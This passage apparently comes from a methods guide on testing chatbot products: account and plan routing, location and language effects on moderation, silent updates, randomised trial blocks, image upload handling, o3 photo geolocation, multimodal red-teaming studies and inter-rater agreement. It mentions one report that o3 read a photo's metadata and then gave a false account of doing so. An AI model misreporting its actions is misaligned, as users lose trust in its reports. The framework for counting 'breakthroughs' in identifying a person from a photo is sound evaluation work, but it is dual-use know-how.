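A person's subscription plan often determines which models they can use. In April 2026, for instance, GPT-5.3 Instant was the default for every ChatGPT user, while only paying subscribers could use GPT-5.4. It is less clear whether the same model gives the same answers on different plans. Wang and colleagues used one plan for each company's product, so they could not test this.

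Usage limits matter especially in a test like the invented one. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that free users who reached their limit would continue on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. A tester who sends 40 messages in a row could reach such a limit partway through, and most or all of the replies in the last condition, wording D, would then come from the smaller model. In the table of results, the effect of the different model would look like an effect of the wording.

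Wang and colleagues spaced out their requests to avoid limits and waited two hours whenever they reached one. Their software also reselected the intended model before every prompt. A person testing by hand can do the same and write down the model's name before and after each trial. This would reveal a switch to another model only if the product displays it.

Companies acknowledge some of this hidden routing, such as OpenAI's plan to move sensitive conversations to other models. But a tester usually cannot tell whether a particular trial was rerouted or was part of an A/B test.

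Wang and colleagues looked for differences between accounts by asking four systems the 200 social bias questions, using three accounts on the same plan for each system. They asked every question three times per account, at about the same time.

| System | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Instant | 93.9% | 90.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 83.8% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
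| Gemini Fast | 91.5% | 91.2% | 91.8% |

The Claude and Gemini accounts were very similar, which is good evidence against large differences between those accounts. The ChatGPT result is less clear because one account scored about three points below the other two. Wang and colleagues calculated that a spread this large would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time if the accounts were the same, so they did not count it as significant. Their calculation was less likely to detect a real difference because it did not take into account that all three accounts answered the same questions.

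Three accounts are also too few to find a rare experiment. If a company showed a new version to a random 5 percent of accounts, the chance that none of the three had it would be about 86 percent. A tester with a single account would miss it 95 percent of the time, and the rest of the time would see only the experimental version and mistake it for the ordinary product.

Many products show when they have searched the web and let users turn search off. Wang and colleagues turned off the tools in ChatGPT and Claude but could not turn off Gemini's web search, so they began every Gemini prompt with a request not to use it. They did this both on the website and through the API, which kept the wording the same but did not guarantee that Gemini complied.

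### Location and language

A company can estimate a visitor's location from their network address, and may then block the service, apply local rules, or show search results for that country. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues for a security conference in February 2026, measured how much models' treatment of sensitive topics varied with place and language.

The researchers collected 1,118 sensitive statements and questions about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and other topics. They sent selections of these, in 13 languages, to eight models through the companies' APIs. They used virtual private networks (VPNs), which route internet traffic through a computer somewhere else, to make the requests appear to come from 12 countries. They counted a reply as "moderated" if the model refused outright, evaded the question, added excessive disclaimers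 or otherwise held back.

Requests from Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0 percent, compared with an average of 29.8 percent across all locations. The Russian rate could be higher even if no model treated Russian users differently, because only three of the eight models were available there. Those three included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which moderated more than any other model in the study (38.4 percent), but not GPT-4.1, which moderated least (20.6 percent). The averages for Cuba and Iran have the same problem, because the researchers could reach only DeepSeek's model from those countries.

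Comparing one model across countries avoids this confound. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated replies to statements about German politics more than 50 percent of the time from India, about 35 percent from Germany and about 29 percent from Brazil. This is better evidence that location can matter, but it probably exaggerates the typical effect. Lipphardt and colleagues highlighted this case because it was among the most variable of many combinations of model, country and topic, and some combinations will vary a lot by chance. They also sent each query only once. For each topic, they chose up to ten statements to send from every country and drew up to ten more at random, so the sets may have differed between countries.

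The effect of language was clearer:

| Language | Moderated replies |
|---|---|
| Zulu | 33.8% |
| German | 27.6% |
| Portuguese | 22.4% |

The gap between Zulu and Portuguese is more than 11 percentage points. These figures average over all the locations, so location is unlikely to explain the gap. German prompts received the most outright refusals, and Zulu prompts the most evasions and other soft moderation. Lipphardt and colleagues suspect that the models saw little Zulu in training and are therefore more cautious with it, but did not test this. The translations could also have contributed, although native speakers checked them.

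A later test may find different percentages, because the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier and the researchers did not test the companies' websites. Still, someone comparing wordings by hand should keep the language the same and avoid turning a VPN on or off partway through. If they run half the trials at home and half on a trip abroad, they should test every condition in both places.

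### Silent updates

A test can also go out of date while the product's name stays the same. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and many users complained that the model had become too flattering. The company withdrew the update after about a week. Anyone who tested ChatGPT only during that week measured behaviour that users soon stopped seeing.

Kirgis and colleagues found a larger change through the API. They compared their own tests of ChatGPT-5 from early October 2025 with Spiral-Bench results from mid-August, shortly after the model's launch. Their study was based on Spiral-Bench, and the comparison used only the 14 openings that both tests shared. A GPT-5 model graded the replies. In August, ChatGPT-5 scored roughly ten times higher for negative behaviours, such as reinforcing delusions, than for positive ones, such as disagreeing with the user. In October, it scored roughly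 ten times higher for the positive behaviours.

Both tests used the API name that points to ChatGPT's current version, so OpenAI most likely changed the version behind the name. A difference in how the two tests were run could also have changed the scores, but it should have affected ChatGPT-4o too, and that model's scores were about the same on both dates. With only two dates, the comparison can't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. It also doesn't show that the public website changed in the same way.

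More frequent measurements can narrow down the date of a change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tests several models every two weeks. It asks each model to repeat text from the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, and records how often the model refuses. The researchers fixed the version of each page so that later edits to Wikipedia could not affect the results.

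In August 2025, the system recorded a substantial rise in GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat material about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing material about abortion medication. OpenAI had not announced either change. Dai and colleagues point out that the first coincided with heightened concern about the war in Gaza, and the second with a Texas bill to allow lawsuits against people who post abortion medication. The timing doesn't establish that these events caused the changes, and the researchers suggest them only as leads to investigate.

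Regular monitoring also requires a consistent method. In the first round, text length was a stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals. From 15 August 2025, Dai and colleagues shortened the page and tried again after such refusals. This could lower the number of refusals without any change in the model. It could not explain the rise in refusals for material about Israel, because a second attempt can only remove refusals from the count.

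AI Watchman's dates are approximate because each round of queries takes about ten days and the system labels all the responses with the day the round finished. It can place a change within a few weeks, but not on a particular day. It also uses the API rather than ChatGPT itself, so it estimates what ChatGPT users would see by combining the model's refusals with those of a separate OpenAI filter.

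Hand testers cannot prevent updates, but they can plan around announced ones. Pu and colleagues collected their main results between 1 and 22 April 2026, after an update to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March and before the release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Such timing does not protect against unannounced changes. Wang and colleagues found that the hour and the day of the week explained almost none of the variation in whether systems answered ordinary benchmark questions correctly.

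### Paired accounts in earlier audits of search engines

Researchers who audited search engines faced many of the same problems before chatbots became popular. Two people who search for the same words may see different results because of personalisation, their locations, or changes in the results from moment to moment. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed a way to separate these causes.

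One study ran the same searches at the same time from pairs of accounts that were as alike as possible, so any difference in their results was noise. It then compared a control account with one that differed in a single feature. The feature had a measurable effect only if the results differed more than those of the matched pair.

"Measuring Personalization of Web Search" compared the Google results of 200 real users with those of control accounts and found that personalisation changed 11.7 percent of results on average. In further tests with accounts created for the study, only being logged in and the network address had a measurable effect. One search could also affect the next if it followed within about ten minutes, so the researchers waited 11 minutes between searches.

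The same reasoning applies to chatbots, but their replies vary so much that a single pair is not enough. Pu and colleagues' repeated runs, like Hannak and colleagues' identical accounts, showed how much results differed when nothing relevant had changed.

Paired accounts could test whether the tester's 30 earlier attempts helped produce the breakthroughs in condition D. The tester would create pairs of new accounts with the same plan and settings. In each pair, the tester would first send the photograph 30 times with wordings A to C from one account and nothing from the other, then send it with wording D from both at the same time. If the accounts with a history produced breakthroughs much more often, the history would be a likely cause. Each pair requires at least 32 messages for one comparison, and the test would probably need many pairs because breakthroughs are rare.

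### How Wang and colleagues isolated their sessions

The study by Wang and colleagues combines most of the controls in this section. Its procedure had these steps:

1. The researchers created five ChatGPT, three Claude and three Gemini accounts. All the accounts for one product had the same plan and visible settings, with memory and other personalisation turned off.
2. For each of the five runs, they created new Chrome profiles, so that no cookies or local storage carried over from earlier runs. They logged in by hand and rotated the runs among the accounts.
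3. They sent every request from the same network.
4. Before each prompt, the software opened a new conversation and selected the model again, at least according to the paper's main description.
5. The software typed the prompt into the box. It did not paste, because one website turned long pasted prompts into file attachments.
6. When every website and API session was ready, the software submitted the question to all of them within seconds.
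7. The researchers kept refusals as results. The software tried again only after technical failures, such as a reply that never finished.

In the fifth step, a tester can easily change the input without meaning to. If one person pastes a long prompt and another types it, the chatbot may receive the pasted prompt as a file and the typed one as a message. The seventh step matters because a tester who retries after refusals but stops after a success will overestimate the breakthrough rate.

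Submitting the questions together helps protect the comparison between websites and the API from updates, but not comparisons between benchmarks. The benchmarks ran at different times during data collection, which lasted from 6 March to 24 May 2026, so a system's scores on two of them could differ partly because the product had changed in between.

The researchers could not control every variable. Rotating accounts could reduce the influence of any single account, but the researchers still could not tell which A/B tests the accounts were in or how the companies routed each request. They also note that their short benchmark prompts may not represent longer conversations, where the product's other components could have different effects. Turning off personalisation made the runs more comparable but less like the experience of people who leave it on.

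Most of this procedure needs no special software. A tester can create a new browser profile, turn off memory, check the selected model and start a new conversation before each trial. Submitting trials simultaneously is harder by hand, but choosing a better order for them gives much of the same benefit.

### Ten randomised blocks

The tester in the invented example could keep the same 40 trials but divide them into ten blocks. Each block would contain every wording once, in a random order. The first three blocks might look like this:

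| Block | First trial | Second trial | Third trial | Fourth trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | D | B |
| 2 | B | D | A | C |
| 3 | D | C | B | A |

The tester would draw the order of all ten blocks before starting and follow it without changing it. Each trial would use a new browser profile and a new temporary chat, with memory, custom instructions and web search turned off where possible. The tester would check the model's name, upload the photograph again and complete each block without a long break.

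If the developer updated the product between the fifth and sixth blocks, every wording would have five trials before the update and five after. A gradual change over the day would also affect the four wordings about equally. The random order within each block keeps any wording from always coming first or last, which matters if each attempt affects the next.

Randomisation also lets the tester calculate how likely the result would be by chance. Suppose the wording makes no difference and two breakthroughs happen in different blocks. Each breakthrough is equally likely to fall on any of the four wordings, so the chance that both fall on D is 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16. The chance that both fall on the same wording, whichever it is, is 1 in 4. Two breakthroughs with one wording would therefore be weak evidence that the wording matters. The tester can't make this calculation for the original test,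 because D wasn't put last at random.

A tester who has finished the original 40 trials can run a shorter check by trying wording A ten more times. If A now produces breakthroughs too, something other than the wording of D is probably responsible. Ten more refusals would make that explanation somewhat less likely but would not rule it out, because at a breakthrough rate of 20 percent, ten independent trials produce no breakthroughs about 11 percent of the time.

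With blocks, the account would still accumulate requests about the same photograph, and the company might respond to that pattern even if each conversation were new. This would affect all four wordings about equally, but it could raise or lower the overall breakthrough rate. The results would also come from only one account, one plan and one location.

Running two complete blocks on each of five accounts would make the result depend less on any one account. The tester should try every wording on every account, because otherwise differences between accounts could be mistaken for effects of the wording. This design would still not test the effects of the photograph, the general period of testing or any hidden routing. The tester would also still know which wording produced each reply when deciding whether it counts as a breakthrough, which could bias the decision.

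## What images, audio and video add to the problem

In the invented test, the tester uploads one photograph 40 times. The model may not receive the same picture each time, even if every trial starts in a clean browser and a new conversation, because the product can change the file after upload. A picture or recording can also contain information the tester never looks at, such as the coordinates of where a phone captured it.

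### The path of an uploaded file

Products handle uploads in different ways, and the screen rarely shows which steps took place. These are the main points where two apparently identical trials can differ:

| Step | Possible difference between trials | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the file | One trial uses the original and another a screenshot or compressed copy | Upload the same saved file every time |
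| Cropping, resizing and recompression | The website and the phone app reduce the picture by different amounts | Use one device and one way of uploading |
| File name and metadata | A name, date or set of coordinates reaches the model | Use a neutral name and remove the metadata |
| Reading text in the picture | The model reads a sign correctly once and misreads it later | List all the legible text beforehand |
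| Handling speech | The product mishears a word, or the speaker's tone changes | Use one recording for every trial |
| Making an image or video | The chatbot rewrites the request before passing it to a separate generator | Save the rewritten request if the product shows it |
| Filtering | A filter stops the request, the upload or the finished result | Copy any error message word for word |

Resizing can remove small details such as the lettering on a licence plate, but some models can recover them. Willison (2025) describes one test in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*. He gave a photograph of 3,456 by 4,608 pixels to o3, then a new OpenAI model in ChatGPT, and it spent almost seven minutes running code to crop and enlarge parts of the image. Willison suspected that o3 normally processes pictures at quite a low resolution, so zooming in reveals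 more. If he is right, two trials with the same file could differ because the model enlarges different parts.

A file's name can affect the result too. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three current models to score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He gave each document six file names, such as "Document" and "Document_from_Claude", and each model scored every combination 152 times. Changing the name typically changed the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but for one document Claude Sonnet 5.5's averages differed by as much as 0.85.

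Popov had to write the file name into the prompt because the service he used removed the names of uploaded files. He therefore also ran a small exploratory check with Claude and one document. With the neutral name, the average score was 5.57 when the document's text was in the prompt and 4.77 when he uploaded the file. He worked with text documents, so the effects could be larger or smaller for photographs.

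The tester can check whether a file name could give away the answer in the invented test by renaming a harmless picture with an unusual word and asking the chatbot what the file is called. If it answers correctly, the name reaches the model. A wrong answer is less informative, because the model could receive the name and fail to report it.

Text inside a picture can influence the reply through its appearance as well as its meaning. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) examined how far models follow evidence shown as an image of text. Making all the text red or the whole background yellow had little effect, but highlighting only the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect. A tester should therefore avoid circling or highlighting something in only one copy of a picture.

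A product may convert speech into text, so that the model receives the words without the tone of voice, or it may pass the sound directly to the model, which could then respond to an accent, a hesitation or background noise. A tester who asks the same question aloud 40 times makes 40 different recordings. With video, a product may ignore the soundtrack, or examine only some of the frames and so miss a name that is visible for half a second.

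Requests for a new image or video add more variation. If the chatbot rewrites the request, 20 identical prompts can reach the generator as 20 different ones, and the generator usually adds more randomness. The company can also change a filter without changing the chatbot or the generator.

### Recording where each trial ended

Several parts of the product can stop or change a request, so recording only whether the product complied often leaves out something important. The product may refuse in its text reply but still show an image. A filter may remove an image after the generator has finished it. Or the product may carry out a harmless version of the request, such as changing the background when the tester asked it to change the person.

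A tester who asks for an edited picture could use these codes:

| Code | Where the trial ended | What the tester sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Upload | The file never finishes uploading |
| 1 | Before any reply | An error or warning, with no answer |
| 2 | Text reply | A refusal in words, with no picture |
| 3 | After generation began | A picture that appears in part or in full and then disappears |
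| 4 | Delivery of something else | A finished picture that does not meet the definition of a breakthrough |
| 5 | Delivery as requested | A finished picture that meets the definition |

The tester should record the text of the reply in its own column. If the chatbot refuses in words but delivers the forbidden picture, the trial gets code 5 and a note about the refusal. The codes cover only what the tester can see, and a generic error might come from a filter or an overloaded server, so code 1 should count as a refusal only if the error message identifies it as one.

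Suppose that 20 trials end with two errors (code 1), seven refusals (code 2), two pictures that disappear (code 3), five harmless alterations (code 4) and four breakthroughs (code 5). The breakthrough rate for what reaches the user is 4 out of 20, or 20 percent. If both pictures that disappeared also met the definition, the generator made a forbidden picture in 30 percent of trials, a figure that helps an engineer judge the final filter. The same trials give 45 percent if every finished picture that stayed on the screen counts as a success, but that figure mixes breakthroughs with harmless results.

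### How o3 guessed where photographs came from

In April 2025, people discovered that o3 could often work out where a photograph was taken. They then tried to find out whether it relied on the visible scene or on some other source.

| Other possible source | Check that testers made | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates in the file's EXIF data, which a camera or phone stores with the picture | Upload a screenshot instead | The screenshot may also change the resolution |
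| The user's approximate location | Use photographs from far away | The product may still know about the user's travels |
| Facts from earlier conversations | Turn memory off | The tester relies on the setting to work |
| A copy of the picture online | Use unpublished photographs | Similar pictures of the place may exist |

Willison turned off ChatGPT's memory and uploaded a photograph from a bar near his home in El Granada, California. The model's first guess was Cambria, about 200 miles away, and its second was "Half Moon Bay–El Granada". Willison argued that it could not have read the coordinates in the photograph's metadata, because it would then have named El Granada first. His argument is reasonable, although another user reported that o3 had used code to read a picture's metadata and then gave a false account of doing so. Willison also got equally good results from screenshots without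 the metadata.

Willison later discovered that ChatGPT gave o3 his approximate location, listed as Half Moon Bay, the town next to El Granada. This undermines the second guess, because o3 already had part of the answer. He therefore tried screenshots of photographs from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, thousands of miles from home, and found the answers convincing.

He also tried the El Granada picture in Google's Gemini, which openly used his location to answer. When he sent the picture to Gemini 2.5 Pro through the API, the model confidently named a restaurant in a different Californian town. Comparing the two replies is a good way to spot location information leaking from the product, although the model may also have differed.

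Scott Alexander used stricter controls in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. GeoGuessr is a game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. Alexander took one picture from Street View and the others from his own unpublished photographs. He removed the metadata by pasting screenshots into a drawing program, and he flipped every picture horizontally to make it harder to match with Street View. All but one of the places were more than 1,000 miles from him.

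| Picture | True location | First guess by o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The correct region, then a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and an invented flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| Student bedroom | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
| Close-up of grass | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
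| Close-up of brown water | Mekong River, Thailand | Ganges, India |
| House | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The Nepal result is hard to explain by metadata or the user's location, and Alexander had never given o3 any indication that he had been to Nepal. His prompt, which he got from the journalist Kelsey Piper, also included an instruction not to use metadata or the user's network address. That instruction was a much weaker control than removing the metadata, because Alexander could not enforce it.

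In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a reader objected that the area around Everest is an obvious guess for a photograph of a flag in the high mountains. A model can guess correctly by knowing where people tend to take pictures. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, responded by testing the model on two more mountain photographs. It recognised Mount Fuji, but its first five guesses for Mount Olympus were wrong, and it included Olympus among its guesses only after he uploaded a less closely cropped version.

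Another reader gave o3 ten photographs with the metadata removed, each in a separate conversation. Four guesses were within about 3 km, three were 230 to 760 km away, and three were 3,800 to 10,500 km away. The median error was about 255 km, while the mean was about 2,100 km. For two of the four best results, the reader had to ask for a more precise place, so the score depends on how many messages a trial allows. The reader noticed that o3 did best at tourist destinations. This fits the results for Nepal and Fuji, but the reader arrived at the explanation after seeing the answers.

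*o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a five-round match between o3 and Sam Patterson, a strong GeoGuessr player. The model won narrowly on points, although its guess was closer than Patterson's in only two rounds. Patterson also added false coordinates to some pictures and reminded o3 to read them. The model rejected a location in Bangkok because the scene looked Andean. This shows that it did not accept the metadata blindly, but it could still have used correct metadata, which would agree with the scene. False coordinates a few hundred kilometres away, in similar countryside, would have been a harder test.

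Web search may also have helped o3. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson, who thought it probably did in the Austrian round, where the model mentioned a website that named the town. He found o3 very capable in the rounds without search.

Patterson, quoted by Willison (2025), explained that Street View pictures differ between countries in image quality, visible vehicles and stitching faults, and that players can sometimes recognise a country from these alone. A model could do the same, but the skill would not transfer to a holiday photograph. Downloaded pictures can also be a poor choice. The reporter in TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT* started with a picture from an article about the 26 best beaches, and thought afterwards that he had given the answer away.

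The tests with unpublished photographs from distant places are good evidence that o3 could sometimes identify a location from the scene alone. They don't measure how often it would succeed with other people's photographs, because the testers chose their own pictures, often picking the hardest or most surprising ones they could.

### Measurements since the amateur tests

Researchers have since used larger sets of pictures and prepared them more strictly. *Where on Earth?* (2025), for example, removes EXIF and other metadata from every image in its benchmark. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which o3 located 50 personal selfies much more accurately than non-experts, but the selfies came from the internet, so some could have been in the model's training data.

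*AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) checked for this problem by comparing models' results on Street View images with their results on 270 new photographs taken in South Korea and stripped of metadata. Some models were less accurate on the new photographs when guesses had to be within 1 km, and Gemini's accuracy fell most. But most models did better on the new photographs when the limit was 100 metres or 20 km, probably because these pictures were sharper and had clearer text. Familiarity with Street View may therefore help some models, but it can't explain all of their success.

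Newer models still vary greatly, and much depends on how close a guess must be to count as correct. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) reports these shares of correct guesses on one set of images:

| Model | Within 500 m | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.3% | 39.4% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 57.5% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 14.9% | 54.7% | 78.8% |

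The success rate for GPT-5.5 could be 5 or 68 percent, depending on how close a guess must be to count as correct, and the Gemini model that scores higher than the other at 500 metres scores lower at 25 km. Averages can be just as misleading. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 km but a mean error of 521 km, because a few guesses were extremely far away.

*GeoAgent* (2026) also compared models with people. Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km, compared with 996 km for the human reference group. It named the right city about half the time, while the human group did so 7 percent of the time. The gap may be much smaller for some people, since Patterson lost only narrowly to o3.

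Removing the metadata isolates the model's skill at reading a scene, which is what most of these researchers want to measure. Someone who uploads an original photograph to an app with access to their location may get a more accurate answer than the benchmarks suggest.

### The same prompts with and without images

Adding an image to a request might also make a model more likely to give a harmful answer. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, tested this with 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Twenty-six experienced red-teamers wrote the prompts in pairs, one with an image and an equivalent one with only text. Four models answered each prompt once through the API, producing 2,904 responses. Seventeen annotators rated the responses from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which model had answered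 or whether the prompt included an image.

In a second phase, the researchers gave the same prompts to newer models from the same companies, and 12 annotators rated the 2,904 new responses. The table gives the rate of harmful responses in each phase:

| Earlier model → newer model | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 8% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% → 19% | 14% → 20% |
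| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 61% → 50% | 64% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 45% → 35% | 32% → 33% |

In the first phase, text-only prompts led to slightly more harmful responses overall than prompts with images, 35 percent compared with 31 percent, but Qwen VL Plus showed the opposite pattern. In the second phase, the difference almost disappeared for every model except Pixtral Large. Any general rule about whether images make chatbots safer or less safe would therefore have failed for at least one model in the first phase and needed revising for the second.

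In some pairs, one version of the prompt was harder to understand than the other. For example, the text version of one prompt names a singer, while the image version shows only her photograph. A harmless reply to the photograph might reflect good judgement or a failure to recognise her.

Van Doren and Ford describe the percentages in one place as a share of responses and in another as a share of prompts, but the published counts match the share of individual ratings of 2 or higher, which includes replies that an annotator considered only mildly harmful. For the GPT models, this share rose from 19 to 27 percent between the phases, but the share of ratings of 3 (moderately harmful) or higher fell from 15 to 13 percent. For Claude, both shares rose.

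Some of these changes may come from the annotators. The two phases used different groups, and if the second group was quicker to choose "mildly harmful", the newer models would look worse.

Refusal rates changed even more. Complete refusals made up 63 percent of annotators' ratings of GPT-4o, but only 0.4 percent of those of GPT-5. Most of GPT-5's replies engaged with the request in a way annotators considered harmless. Van Doren and Ford argue that researchers should report refusals separately from the harmfulness of the other replies. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would get the same score as one that answers everything safely.

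The results varied far more between prompts than between annotators. In the first phase, the standard deviation was 1.92 for prompts and 0.66 for annotators, on the log-odds scale. If a typical prompt received harmful ratings 20 percent of the time, a prompt one standard deviation above it would receive them about 63 percent of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation below it about 4 percent. For annotators, the same calculation gives about 33 and 11 percent. Some of the variation between prompts is due to chance, because each model answered each prompt only once, but prompts also varied much more than annotators in an analysis of both phases combined.

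The single photograph in the invented test could likewise be unusually easy or hard for the chatbot to refuse. The tester could use a different photograph in each of the ten randomised blocks, which would test all four wordings on ten photographs and still take only 40 trials.

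## How responses are labelled, and what one unchecked rater can hide

Using ten photographs in randomised blocks would improve the invented test, but the result would still depend on how one person labelled 40 replies. The table has only two breakthroughs, so changing one label could lower the count to one or raise it to three.

### Writing the definition first

The invented test counts a reply as a breakthrough if it gives the person's real name. This sounds precise, but some replies could reasonably go either way:

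| Reply | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| The correct full name, after "this might be" | Breakthrough, because the user now has the name |
| The correct name, then a refusal to confirm it | Breakthrough, for the same reason |
| The correct first name only | Not a breakthrough, but recorded separately |
| Five possible names, one of them correct | Not a breakthrough, but recorded separately |
| A wrong name, stated confidently | Not a breakthrough, although the product tried to identify the person |

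Other rules would be defensible, but the tester should write down the chosen rules before reading any replies, so that the same rules apply to every condition. If an unexpected reply requires a new rule, the tester should apply that rule to all 40 replies.

Researchers often test for harm without defining it. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models. Of these, 23 had no definition of harm and only five had an original one. Most of the others used a definition from earlier work or relied on an automated rater to decide what was harmful.

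Wan and colleagues also describe a borderline case in which a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Two automated raters flagged the story as violent, while two others treated it as parody. A rater who asks whether the model did what was requested would reach a different answer from one who asks whether the story could cause any harm. For their own labels, the researchers counted a fake news reply only if it had a plausible harmful consequence. For requests about weapons or hacking, they counted a reply that gave steps even if the steps would not work.

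### What the rater knows and hopes

The tester in the invented example knows which wording produced each reply, and has probably started to hope for a breakthrough after 30 refusals in a row. Suppose no reply in the test meets the definition. The tester labels every reply to wordings A, B and C correctly, but reads the replies to D more generously and counts one in five as a breakthrough. On average, this tester would report no breakthroughs for A, B and C and two for D, as in the table. Even an honest tester could make this error if a few replies were ambiguous.

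Randomising the trial order does not solve the problem if the rater can still see the wording. The usual solution is blinding, which means hiding the condition from the rater. Van Doren and Ford, for example, hid from their annotators which model had answered.

Blinding is harder when the same person runs the test and labels the replies. In Kirgis and colleagues' website conversations, the research assistant who pasted in the messages also graded each reply as it arrived, and so knew which version of ChatGPT had written it. The main findings stayed the same when the researchers used only the grades from a GPT-5 model. The assistants' expectations therefore probably do not explain the findings, although a GPT-5 model is not an ideal neutral judge of ChatGPT-5.

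### Reliable labels can still be wrong

Labels are reliable if different raters, or the same rater on different days, give the same answers. They are valid if they mean what the tester claims.

Suppose the tester reports that the chatbot recognises faces, but the chatbot took the person's name from the filename of the uploaded photo. Ten raters would all agree that the reply contains the correct name. Their labels would be reliable, and valid as a record of whether the chatbot gave the name, but they wouldn't show that it recognised the face.

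Repeating a rating won't reveal a mistake that the rater makes every time. OpenAI Moderation, a content filter and one of the automated raters that Wan and colleagues tested, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It examined the reply without the request and apparently reacted to the subject. A second run would probably have flagged most of the same refusals.

People can make consistent mistakes too. While labelling, Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country's history as plausible. A second annotator who knows equally little about that country may well agree. Finding such an error takes someone with different knowledge, or some replies whose correct label is certain. Such errors are easier to find in the invented test, because the tester can compare each name with the real one.

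### Cohen's kappa for 40 replies

Reliability is easier to measure than validity. Suppose a second rater labels the same 40 replies, and each rater flags two as breakthroughs, but they flag only one reply in common:

| | Second rater: breakthrough | Second rater: refusal |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: breakthrough | 1 | 1 |
| First rater: refusal | 1 | 37 |

The raters agree on 38 of the 40 replies, or 95 percent, but on only one of the three replies that either of them flagged.

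Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for how often two raters would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each rater flags 5 percent of the replies. If they chose those replies at random, they would both flag a reply 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time and both call it a refusal 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5 percent, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

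Raw agreement looks high here because nearly all the replies are refusals. If each rater had flagged 20 of the 40 replies, chance agreement would have been only 50 percent, and the same 95 percent raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90.

Kappa can also be misleading when a category is rare. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, asked three people to classify 57 medical trials. Their observed agreement on whether each trial had assigned individuals or whole communities to treatments was 84 percent, but kappa was only 0.04. One evaluator put every trial in the "individual" category, and the others put nearly all of them there. The confidence interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1, its full possible range, so the estimate was almost uninformative.

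According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model*, some critics object that kappa treats raters as always guessing. When most replies are refusals, two good raters may both label most replies as refusals, but kappa attributes much of that agreement to chance. Zec and colleagues recommend another measure, Gwet's AC1. For two categories, it estimates chance agreement as twice the product of the average share of replies that the raters flagged and the average share that they did not.

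This table compares the measures for four possible second raters, when the first rater has flagged two of the 40 replies:

| Second rater | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the same two replies | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flags two, one in common | 95% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Flags none | 95% | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Flags two, neither in common | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

A second rater who marked every reply as a refusal without reading it would get a slightly higher AC1 than one who confirmed one of the breakthroughs. AC1 is therefore a poor choice for a test whose conclusion depends on a rare category. Kappa separates these two raters, but a single reply can change it a lot. If the rater who confirmed one breakthrough had also flagged the first rater's other one, kappa would rise from 0.47 to 0.79. With so few breakthroughs, the four counts are more useful than either measure. *Measuring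 agreement among several raters classifying subjects* also recommends checking agreement for each category separately.

### Two graders of the same conversations

Raters in published chatbot studies often agree only moderately. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants scored the strength of behaviours in each reply. The correlation between their scores (at most 1) was 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the combined strength of the positive or negative behaviours.

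Agreement also depended on the behaviour. These are the kappas for whether a behaviour was present in a reply:

| Behaviour | Kappa between the assistants |
|---|---|
| Referring the user to outside help | 0.73 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 0.48 |
| Flattery | 0.20 |
| Harmful advice | 0.13 |

A referral is easy to spot because the reply usually mentions a helpline, a doctor or a friend, but deciding whether advice is harmful takes more judgement. The assistants also disagreed about the boundaries between categories. When one marked a passage as escalation or harmful advice, the other often marked it as reinforcing a delusion. Kirgis and colleagues think that more training and fewer overlapping categories would have improved agreement.

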